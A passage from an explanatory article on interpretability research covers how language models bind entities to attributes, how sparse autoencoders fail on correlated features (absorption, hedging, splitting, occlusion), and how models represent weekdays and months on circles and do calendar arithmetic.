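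When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times their standard setting, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which imitate a layer with a large dictionary of features, used nearly all the entries they were given. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the model's structure rather than the method. But with only the pieces marked as needed, the model performed about as well as it had after 12% of its training. A determined search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the output. Bushnaq and colleagues did not look for entities and attributes that share a subspace.

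Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that weights alone can't settle the question, because a matrix can be split in many ways and only the activations show which pieces the model uses. Their method ties each piece to one feature of a sparse dictionary for the activations. They tested pieces of one matrix in Gemma 2 2B by asking a language model to spot which of five text examples didn't belong to a given piece. It succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% with pieces from the weights-first method, which is no better than chance. However, their dictionary has to rebuild the activation as a sum, the assumption that the animals example calls into question.

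### John McCartney and Paul Lennon

If McCartney has his own direction, the model has to construct it from his first name and surname. Early attention layers copy information about "Paul" to the position of "McCartney", so the activation there starts as roughly the sum of the two words' vectors. No dot product with such a sum can separate the correct combinations of first name and surname from the incorrect ones.

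Suppose it gives $s$ for the first name plus $t$ for the surname, and accepts a name when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If it accepts both John Lennon and Paul McCartney, then

$$(s_{\text{John}} + t_{\text{Lennon}}) + (s_{\text{Paul}} + t_{\text{McCartney}}) > 2\theta$$

$$(s_{\text{John}} + t_{\text{McCartney}}) + (s_{\text{Paul}} + t_{\text{Lennon}}) > 2\theta$$

The second line regroups the terms of the first. At least one of its brackets must exceed $\theta$, so the probe also accepts John McCartney or Paul Lennon. The same obstacle arose with the colors of the Othello discs, which sat at opposite corners of a square.

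*Fact Finding*, by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes this argument about Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The team studied how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using about 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. For two-token names, they reduced the relevant part of the model to the sum of the two name vectors followed by five MLP layers. A linear readout of the result gave the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

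The five layers therefore do something nonlinear, and the team measured how much. If a layer were linear, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same vector as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The MLP outputs were mostly 60–70% of the way from that equality to a complete loss of linear structure. The residual stream, which still contains the original sum, was about 30% of the way there after the first of the five layers and about 50% after the last. This is compatible with the linear maps from names to facts, because those maps start from the activation after the lookup.

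The simplest explanation would be that single neurons recognize combinations such as "Michael" and "Jordan", and each writes out everything the model knows about that person. The evidence was against it:

- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers hurt performance, so the layers build on one another's results.
- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The team checked nine facts.
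- Many neurons received input in which earlier layers had already combined the names. In the median case, a neuron's own nonlinearity accounted for only about 23% of its extra response to the right combination.

The team found an alternative, "hash and lookup", more useful. In this account, early layers scramble each name into a vector nearly orthogonal to every other name's, even when the names share a word. Later layers then match the scrambled vectors to facts. The strict version is also false. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe for the sport would do no better than chance on their outputs, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones from the start.

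A scrambled name would be the kind of label chanind asked for, a direction for the person apart from any attribute. To look for one, the team took each athlete's activation and removed the part that lay in the space spanned by all the other athletes. They then applied a neuron that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. On full activations, it ranked a random baseball player above a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. After the removal, it did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

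Despite appearances, the team came to think this is not evidence that each athlete has a private component that the neuron has learned to recognize. The 60% could instead come from what is left of the shared "plays baseball" direction. Each activation contains noise, so the other athletes may not span that direction exactly, and some of it can remain after the removal.

The team says it mostly failed to work out how the lookup happens. They suspect there may be little to find, because no rule connects "Tim Duncan" to basketball and the model has to memorize the link. They recommend treating the early layers as a large table that turns a name into a vector from which later layers can read attributes. They also think it fairly likely that the model has a feature for each entity, such as "is Michael Jordan", though an autoencoder might have to be extremely wide to learn such features.

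### Peter, Luke, the fisherman and the doctor

Even if every person has their own direction, a model still needs to represent which attributes belong to whom. Peter was a fisherman and Luke, according to tradition, a doctor. If a single activation represents both men as a sum, it contains Peter + Luke + fisherman + doctor. The sum would be the same if Peter were the doctor and Luke the fisherman. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck sitting on a capybara, which has the same sum as a capybara sitting on a duck. Keeping track of what belongs to what is called binding.

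Transformers can avoid part of the problem because they keep a separate activation for each token. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several studies which found that models mark an entity and its attribute with their order of mention. Peter and "fisherman" would both carry a mark for "first", and Luke and "doctor" a mark for "second". To answer a question about Luke, the model retrieves the attribute with the matching mark.

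When a text gives several facts about each person, the model's activations mark which person and relation each attribute belongs to, and these marks form a grid. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used passages that say, for example, where each person was born and now lives. In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, two to five directions were enough to predict an attribute's person and relation almost perfectly. Shifting the relation mark by one step made the model favor the answer from the neighboring cell. Disturbing the activations within the subspace spanned by these directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

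Models differ in where they represent which attributes belong to which entity. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which attributes move from one entity to another. In Gemma models, the updated binding appeared in both the queries and the keys of the relevant attention heads, and in Llama models mainly in the keys.

Sometimes one token has to hold facts about two people. One remedy is to pass each person's features through a different matrix before adding them:

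$$r = Ax + By$$

If $A$ and $B$ are suitably different, "doctor" as a property of the first person has a different direction from "doctor" as a property of the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call these directions "echoes" and warn that a sparse autoencoder would list them as separate features without showing that they mean the same thing.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row, each with a trait such as "brave" or "patient". At the end of each sentence, a probe could recover the traits of both the current character and the previous one, along largely unrelated directions. The probe weights for a trait in the two roles had a correlation of only 0.11. The similarities among the traits also differed between the roles, so one set of directions isn't simply a rotated copy of the other.

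These two slots provide only partial binding. Bogdan and Lindsey tested many models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by one in which the two swap roles and the object is drinks. The model has to link "food" to each person in a different way. Most models did badly, including some very large ones, although they had little trouble when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then recent frontier models, were the most reliable, so newer models may be able to do this.

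The filler-role account makes the link between an attribute and its place explicit. It originated in work on tensor products long before transformers, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, August 2026) revived it as a general theory of how language models represent structure. In this account, a filler $f$ is a piece of content, a role $r$ is the place it occupies, and the model stores each pair as the matrix $f r^{\top}$. The activation is the sum of these matrices, flattened into a vector and passed through a linear map.

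For example, let the fillers be fisherman $= (1, 0)$ and doctor $= (0, 1)$, and let the roles be Peter $= (1, 0)$ and Luke $= (0.6, 0.8)$. The sum of the two pairs is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

If the men swapped professions, the rows would swap too, so the table records which man has which profession. Multiplying the table by a vector whose dot product is 1 with Peter and 0 with Luke gives Peter's profession. That vector is $(1, -0.75)$, the reading direction from the earlier examples, and the result is $(1, 0)$, the vector for fisherman. Multiplying by $(0, 1.25)$ gives Luke's profession in the same way.

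Zhang and McCoy tested the theory on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, with subject, verb and object as the roles. In three sentence-embedding models, they fitted the formula to the embedding of the whole sentence, and it explained more than 90% of the variance. In three ordinary language models, including Qwen3-8B, they fitted it to the activation at the final period, and it explained more than 60%. Linear probes calculated directly from the fitted formula were about as accurate as trained ones. They also used the formula to predict the effect of replacing an activation from one sentence with one from another, and across layers and positions these predictions correlated with the real effects at above 0.999.

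These results fit the theory, but most of them would also fit a simpler one in which "chef as subject" and "chef as object" are unrelated features that add up. In the replacement experiments, the formula had 128 dimensions for 82 words and four for three roles, enough to give every word-role pair its own arbitrary vector. Unlike the simpler theory, the original one claims that "chef as subject" and "chef as object" share a filler. The best evidence for this is an exploratory experiment in which the formula also worked for pairs left out of the fitting. However, all the sentences had the same structure, and Zhang and McCoy chose the roles in advance. A text that introduces Peter in one sentence and mentions his boat three sentences later would be a harder test.

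## What sparse autoencoders do with correlated features

Regression recovered the apostles and Beatles directions exactly, but only because someone had labeled both groups. A sparse autoencoder has to find such directions without labels. When features often occur together, its training objective can favor the wrong vectors.

### The equations

For an activation $a$, an SAE calculates the coefficients $f$ and the rebuilt activation $\hat a$ as follows:

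$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a dictionary vector, the SAE's estimate of a writing direction, and each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the matching reading direction. The two $b$ vectors are learned constants. An entry is active when its coefficient is above zero. Training minimizes the average of

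$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The dictionary vectors have length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller. Some newer designs limit the number of active entries instead. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

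### Red triangles

Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" by orthogonal unit vectors $r$ and $t$, so that a red triangle is $r + t$. Separate dictionary entries for the two features reconstruct it with coefficients of 1 and 1, which total 2. A single entry for red triangles, $(r + t)/\sqrt2$, reconstructs it with one coefficient of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the combined entry has a 29% smaller L1 penalty.

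The coefficients must sum to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, and using only an entry with the same direction as the activation reaches that minimum. With unlimited entries, the penalty would therefore be lowest with a separate entry for every activation direction.

Real dictionaries are limited in size, but Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that a combined entry can still displace a rarer feature. With $\lambda = 0.1$, and allowing for the penalty slightly shrinking every coefficient, a red-triangle entry lowers the loss by about 0.056 on each red triangle. An entry for a third feature, such as "striped", lowers it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The red-triangle entry therefore lowers the total loss more if red triangles are more than about 16 times as common as stripes, and feature frequencies in text can easily differ by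 that much.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested a similar case with five colors and three shapes, where each input had one color and one shape. Eight entries would have been enough to represent the colors and shapes separately, but the SAEs learned color-shape combinations.

### John's entry

The same thing can happen to the six names. Assume $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, as it roughly would be if most text mentioned neither group.

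| Names | Activation | Coefficients for $A$, $B$ | Coefficients for $A$, $B$, $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, Andrew | $A$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| John, Paul | $A + B$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1.41 |
| George, Ringo | $B$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

A dictionary with two entries can rebuild every name exactly only if those entries are $A$ and $B$. Adding the combined vector as a third entry lowers the average total from 1.33 to 1.14. The $A$ entry still has exactly the right writing direction, but it is now active only for Peter and Andrew, so a researcher who used it to detect apostles would miss half of them. Its reading direction is now $A - B$, which gives zero for John.

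How much a combined entry reduces the L1 norm of the activations also depends on the angle between the features. If $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $A + B$ has a length of 1.79, and the reduction is only 0.21, compared with 0.59 for perpendicular features. A limit on the number of active entries favors the combination equally at any angle.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers have given names to four ways in which dictionaries go wrong:

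| Failure | What happens | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several entries each cover part of one concept | More splitting |
| Absorption | A general entry is inactive where a more specific one is active | More absorption |
| Hedging | An entry includes part of a correlated feature that has no entry | Less hedging |
| Occlusion | The weaker of two attributes gets few entries or none | Little help in the one case studied |

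Till cites an example of splitting from Anthropic's early work on SAEs. A dictionary with 512 entries had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while a dictionary with 16,384 had separate entries for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic suggested that the model's own features might be even more specific. Till suspects instead that the model represents the word and the subject separately and that the SAE learns combinations of them, as with the red triangle. If so, the vector for "the" in topology should be roughly the sum of a "the" vector and a topology vector, which researchers could check.

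In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs represent a word's first letter, which is known for every word. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B and published SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 entries each. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into an entry for capital L and one for lowercase l. Such splits do little harm, because a researcher can find both entries and use them together.

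Absorption is harder to notice. One entry seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) But it was inactive on "short", where an entry for that word was active instead. The "short" entry's vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for S, about a fifth of the S entry's, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the "short" entry's contribution strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the entry's vector.

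To find the cause, they trained SAEs with four entries on four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the entry for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the vector for feature 1 became a mixture of both features' vectors.

The same could happen with features for musicians and Beatles, since every Beatle is a musician. Suppose a model adds $M$ for musicians and $B$ for Beatles, so that it represents Mick Jagger as $M$ and Lennon as $M + B$. A dictionary with the entries $M$ and $(M + B)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs both exactly, and Lennon's coefficient is 1.41 instead of the total of 2 he would need with separate entries for $M$ and $B$. Two entries are enough to lower the penalty here, while the example of John the apostle and Beatle needed a third. The "musician" entry would be active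 for Jagger but not for Lennon.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main entry is only weakly active or several entries share the absorbed feature. So an inactive "apostle" entry at "Peter" would be poor evidence that the model doesn't represent Peter as an apostle.

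### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave an SAE a single entry for two orthogonal features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Ideally it would represent $f_1$, the more common or equally common one in the main cases, and ignore $f_2$. Whether it did depended on how the features were correlated:

| Chance of $f_2$ when $f_1$ is present | Chance of $f_2$ when $f_1$ is absent | What the entry learned |
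|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $f_1$ |
| 20% | 0% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ |
| 20% | 10% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, unless the penalty was high |
| 10% | 20% | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

The difference of means would make the same kind of error, in the same direction, but the autoencoder's error comes from the squared-error term. In the second row, $f_1$ was present 25% of the time, so the single direction that captures the most of the inputs' squared length is $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$. This is close to the ratio of about one quarter that the SAE learned. A stronger penalty doesn't help in that row because $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, so including $f_2$ in the entry doesn't make the entry active more often.

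To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 entries to a trained SAE and continued training both the original and the enlarged version. If an old entry had been partly representing a feature that now had its own entry, the old entry's vector should have moved along the new entry's vector. They subtracted the movement expected along random vectors. Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 entries, hedging was much worse at 4,096 and below, but it occurred at every size. In one case, they added a single entry that turned out to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old entry that changed most along it represented "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to stylesheets.

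Making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption causes more hedging. For example, an SAE with an entry for the Beatles but none for Liverpool would probably include some of the Liverpool direction in its Beatles vector.

### Mary, John and a supervised standard

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a substitute for one narrow task. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible and the three facts they use, which are the name to predict, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. The researchers approximated each activation as

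$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{predicted}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the overall mean. The vector for "Mary is the predicted name" is the mean activation of all sentences where that is true, minus $\bar a$. This works because the three facts were independent in their sentences. For correlated facts they recommend regression, for the reason the six names showed.

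To change Mary to another name, they subtracted one vector and added another. They then checked whether the model predicted the same word as it did with the activation from a sentence that contained the new name. The predictions matched more than 80% of the time.

For the SAEs, they searched for the few dictionary entries whose removal or addition brought the activation closest to the target, without requiring those entries to have any particular meaning. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this measurement, a dictionary with one entry for every combination of names and order could pass the test by overwriting the whole activation.

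Edits using ordinary SAEs trained on these sentences could change the order but had little success changing the predicted name. Edits using SAEs trained on general web text often had to change 32 or more entries to have a noticeable effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) added newer designs in a revised version of the paper. TopK SAEs trained on the task's sentences were competitive with the supervised dictionary even when an edit could change only two entries.

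This shows that an unsupervised method can come close to the standard under favorable conditions. The researchers set the TopK SAEs to use three active entries, the same as the number of facts, but nobody would know that number for ordinary text. The names were also independent, so the test doesn't show that an SAE would separate "apostle" from "Beatle".

The 2024 version also describes occlusion, in which SAEs miss a feature because another has slightly longer vectors. One attention head used both the predicted name and the repeated name, and removing either had about the same effect on the model's preference between them. But across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties, SAEs found clear dictionary entries for many predicted names and few repeated ones. The supervised vectors for the predicted names were slightly longer, and shortening them within the activations led the SAEs to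 find more of the repeated names.

The loss suggests why a feature's strength affects whether it gets a dictionary entry. If a feature has strength $s > \lambda/2$, an entry for it lowers the loss by $(s - \lambda/2)^2$ each time the feature occurs, so entries for stronger features lower the loss more. But a feature's strength in an activation need not match its importance to the model, so the dictionary can lack a feature that affects the output.

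### Do different dictionaries find the same units?

If SAE entries were a model's basic units, enlarging a dictionary should add new entries without changing the old ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of such units. Feature splitting supports their view, as does the hedging experiment, in which adding 64 entries changed the old ones.

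More data may not solve the problem. In the names task, the SAEs split the order of the two names, which has only two values, across ten or more entries with no clear meaning. These entries were more similar across training runs and datasets than chance would explain. Makelov and colleagues also showed that when activations form two round clusters, a large enough dictionary of suitably random vectors can have a lower loss than the ideal two-entry dictionary, even with unlimited data.

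A second SAE, trained on the dictionary vectors of the first, can also split some of them into parts. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a vector for "Einstein" split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This fits the idea that an entity is a sum of attributes, but the second SAE has the same biases as the first, so its parts may not be basic either.

The features an SAE learns depend on the number of active entries as well as the size of the dictionary. If an SAE could use only one entry for John, it would need a combined vector to rebuild $A + B$ exactly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that the wrong number of active entries leads to wrong features, and that most SAEs in use have too few. In Gemma 2 2B, the number selected by the paper's method also gave the best results on probing tasks, so the choice isn't completely arbitrary.

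### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contain smaller dictionaries within larger ones. The first 128 entries might have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 512, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\sum_m \lVert a - \hat a_m\rVert^2$$

where $\hat a_m$ uses only the first $m$ entries. If the SAE has a sparsity penalty, that is added at each level too.

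This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest level contains only the "musician" entry, $M$. If $M$ is inactive for Lennon, the level rebuilds nothing and has a squared error of 2. If $M$ is active, the error falls to 1, and the larger level only has to add $B$ to complete the reconstruction.

The method depends on general features belonging in the small dictionaries and specific ones in the large. This works for "musician" and "Beatle", because a Beatle is a kind of musician, but neither "apostle" nor "Beatle" is a special case of the other. Nesting would help with "John" only if "apostle" and "Beatle" each had an entry in a smaller dictionary than the one where their combination first appears.

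Small dictionaries also hedge, so the first entry is probably $M$ plus a little of $B$. *HiPACE* (2026) has the same problem in a mathematical model, where the average input contains the parent feature and some of every child. Its argument for Matryoshka training therefore needs an extra assumption to make the first vector point along the parent alone.

Chanin and colleagues tried to make absorption and hedging cancel out. Absorption subtracts the specific features from the general entry's reading direction, while hedging adds them. In an artificial example with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the small dictionary a quarter of the large one's weight in the loss produced nearly perfect entries. For Gemma 2 2B, they used five dictionary sizes, from 128 to 32,768 entries, and gave each about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAEs beat both ordinary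 and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, though more weight on the smaller dictionaries worked better in one test of removing unwanted concepts. They don't expect one setting to balance the errors for every feature.

### Pushing vectors apart

Till proposes adding a penalty on the cosines between dictionary vectors. The combined vector $(A + B)/\sqrt2$ has a cosine of 0.71 with both $A$ and $B$, so the penalty would discourage keeping all three. A commenter ran a quick trial of this kind of penalty on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active entries. The trial didn't establish whether the new entries were closer to the model's features.

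The penalty relies on the true features being nearly orthogonal, which is least likely to hold for correlated features. Networks with too few dimensions for their features often place related ones close together, as the Wikipedia autoencoder did. If a model stored $A$ and $B$ as vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6, the penalty would push the dictionary away from the correct vectors.

A common measure of combined features has the same weakness. *Tree SAE* (2026) finds each dictionary vector's highest cosine with any other, averages these values, and treats a high average as a sign of duplicated information. A dictionary that correctly copied a model's overlapping features would also score badly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs do well on a test of combined features. If that test relies on these cosines, the good score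 could partly reflect vectors that are further apart than the model's own features.

### Choosing entries one at a time

Costa and colleagues proposed matching-pursuit SAEs in 2025. Instead of calculating all the coefficients at once, these SAEs choose entries in sequence:

1. Find the dictionary vector $w$ with the largest dot product with what remains of the activation, $r$.
2. Use that dot product as the coefficient and replace $r$ with $r - (w \cdot r)\,w$.
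3. Repeat until $k$ steps are complete.

For Lennon, whose entries $M$ and $B$ are orthogonal, the method picks one, subtracts it, and then finds the other. Each subtraction leaves a remainder orthogonal to the vector just chosen, so the coefficients are correct if the features present are orthogonal.

If the directions overlap, the method can fail even with a perfect dictionary. For example, John's activation, $(1.6, 0.8)$, is the sum of $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0.6, 0.8)$, and its dot product with each is 1.6. If the method picks $A$ first, the remainder is $(0, 0.8)$, which gives $B$ a coefficient of 0.64. The coefficients are then 1.6 and 0.64 instead of 1 and 1, and the remainder is $(-0.38, 0.29)$. More steps with these two entries can't correct the error, because neither has a positive dot product with the remainder.

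The method also allows combined entries. If the dictionary contained $(A + B)/\sqrt2$, matching pursuit would choose it first for John, because no unit vector has a larger dot product with $A + B$.

### Tests with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared several SAE designs on artificial activations whose true features were all known. The activations had 768 dimensions and were built from 16,384 features. About two-thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies in which a specific feature could occur only with its more general parent, and the features also had random correlations. The SAEs had 4,096 dictionary entries, because real SAEs probably also have fewer entries than the model has features.

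Matryoshka SAEs identified features best, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best but identified features poorly. The comparison did not include an orthogonality penalty.

Linear probes trained with labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. No SAE matched them, even though the data were constructed as sums of directions. A poor SAE result is therefore weak evidence against linear representation. The result is also a reason to use labels for concepts that are easy to label, such as "apostle".

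Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but identified the features less well. The example with John suggests a possible reason. After an overlapping feature leaves a false remainder, a large dictionary will often have an unrelated entry that points in roughly the same direction as the remainder, and the next step can add that entry. In a separate test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

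Increasing the random correlations in the first benchmark lowered F1 only slightly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hierarchy, an extreme form of correlation, and overlap between directions had much larger effects. But the random correlations were weak. By the paper's formulas, a typical pair had a correlation of about ±0.05 in the standard setting, and a cap in the procedure kept it below about 0.1 in the strongest one. Features under the same parent could never occur together. The benchmark is therefore more informative about groups where one contains the other, such as Christians and Catholics, than about groups that only share some members, such as apostles and Beatles.

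## Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some language models represent the seven days of the week as points on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from single directions, so it can only represent the days as separate directions. It is unclear whether the week is one two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that happen to lie in a plane.

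### Features that can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, answer this with a definition. For them, a feature assigns a vector $f$ to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the coordinates, the vector divides into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

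- The parts are statistically independent, which makes the feature separable. Their example is a place's latitude and longitude.
- On some of the inputs, one part is always zero, which makes the feature a mixture. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature that meets neither condition, however one rotates it, is irreducible. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues score each condition by degree. The separability index is the mutual information between the two parts (how much one reveals about the other), at the rotation where it is smallest. Despite the name, a high score means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of examples that fit into a thin band around a line:

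$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The triangle of religions from the second section is a mixture by this measure. A line through the Christian and Muslim corners contains two-thirds of the examples if the three groups are equally common, so the index is 0.67. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, no line passes through more than two of them, so the index is 0.29. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, six of the seven would have a value of zero along the Tuesday direction, so the index would be 0.86.

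Taken literally, the definition would count even the seven points on the circle as a mixture, because a line can pass through any two of them. The scores are therefore more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. The test also needs more than three values, because three evenly spaced points on a circle are also the corners of a triangle. The three religions in that example could equally well lie on a circle.

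### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. An autoencoder that rebuilt points on a circle from only two dictionary vectors would need both for nearly every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expected autoencoders to learn many vectors spread around the circle, with neighbors pointing in similar directions. So they grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the result along its top principal components.

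In GPT-2 small, they found the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. They found the weekdays and months in Mistral 7B too. They also automatically scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 for irreducibility, and the weekday, month and year circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Most groups looked reducible. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes on this work, separability scores were mostly below 0.2 and mixture scores mostly above 0.4.

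Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few circles or other shapes they could interpret. Such shapes may be rare, or most irreducible features may have more than two dimensions, in which case their tests on two-dimensional projections would tend to miss them.

### Saturday plus three days

A circle would be a convenient place to do calendar arithmetic. Put Monday at 0° and move 51.4° (a seventh of a turn) for each day. Saturday is then at 257.1°, and three days is a turn of 154.3°. Together they make 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of Tuesday. In coordinates, the turn is a matrix multiplication:

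$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.90 & -0.43\\ 0.43 & -0.90\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.22\\-0.97\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.62\\0.78\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector on the left represents Saturday, and the one on the right represents Tuesday. Wrapping around from Sunday to Monday takes no extra step. But the matrix depends on the number of days, so a model that handles any number of days has to multiply the two inputs together, which adding vectors can't do.

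Engels and colleagues tested three models on 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and on 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, even though its representations of weekdays and months form circles.

To test whether the two larger models used their circles, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to the day's position on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score averaged 2.58 above the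 old one's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of the new answer. The plane found with the autoencoder worked nearly as well, with a difference of 2.01. When the researchers moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers suggested that the angle encoded the day.

These experiments show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they add days by rotating around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which day is three days after Saturday, it instead treats Saturday as 6, adds 3 to get 9, and only then converts 9 into Tuesday.

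The researchers located the addition step at layer 18, at the last token of the question. When they copied the part of the activation that represents the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model output the sum, 14, or sometimes 114. It gave one of these in more than 60% of these trials and never named a month. The circle of months was present at the month token, but at the last token the researchers could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

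Counting up and converting also explains the model's mistakes. On a circle, Saturday plus three days should be no harder than Monday plus three, but accuracy falls with each wrap:

| Task | No wrap | One wrap | Two wraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

The model had often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. Copying the sum from those months questions into an addition problem produced the correct number 63% of the time.

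The model still uses circles for the addition itself, but they have the periods of decimal arithmetic. It represents a sum by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the period-10 circle, 6 is at 216° and adding 3 moves it 108° to 324°, the position of 9. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on that circle but are on opposite sides of the period-20 circle. Just 28 neurons perform most of this computation at layer 18, and removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training on the months task sharpened the decimal circles.

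Llama 3.1 uses two-dimensional features, but it doesn't add days using the circle of weekdays that is easy to see in its activations. Feucht and colleagues studied only that model, and Mistral may work differently.

### How a circle can be linear

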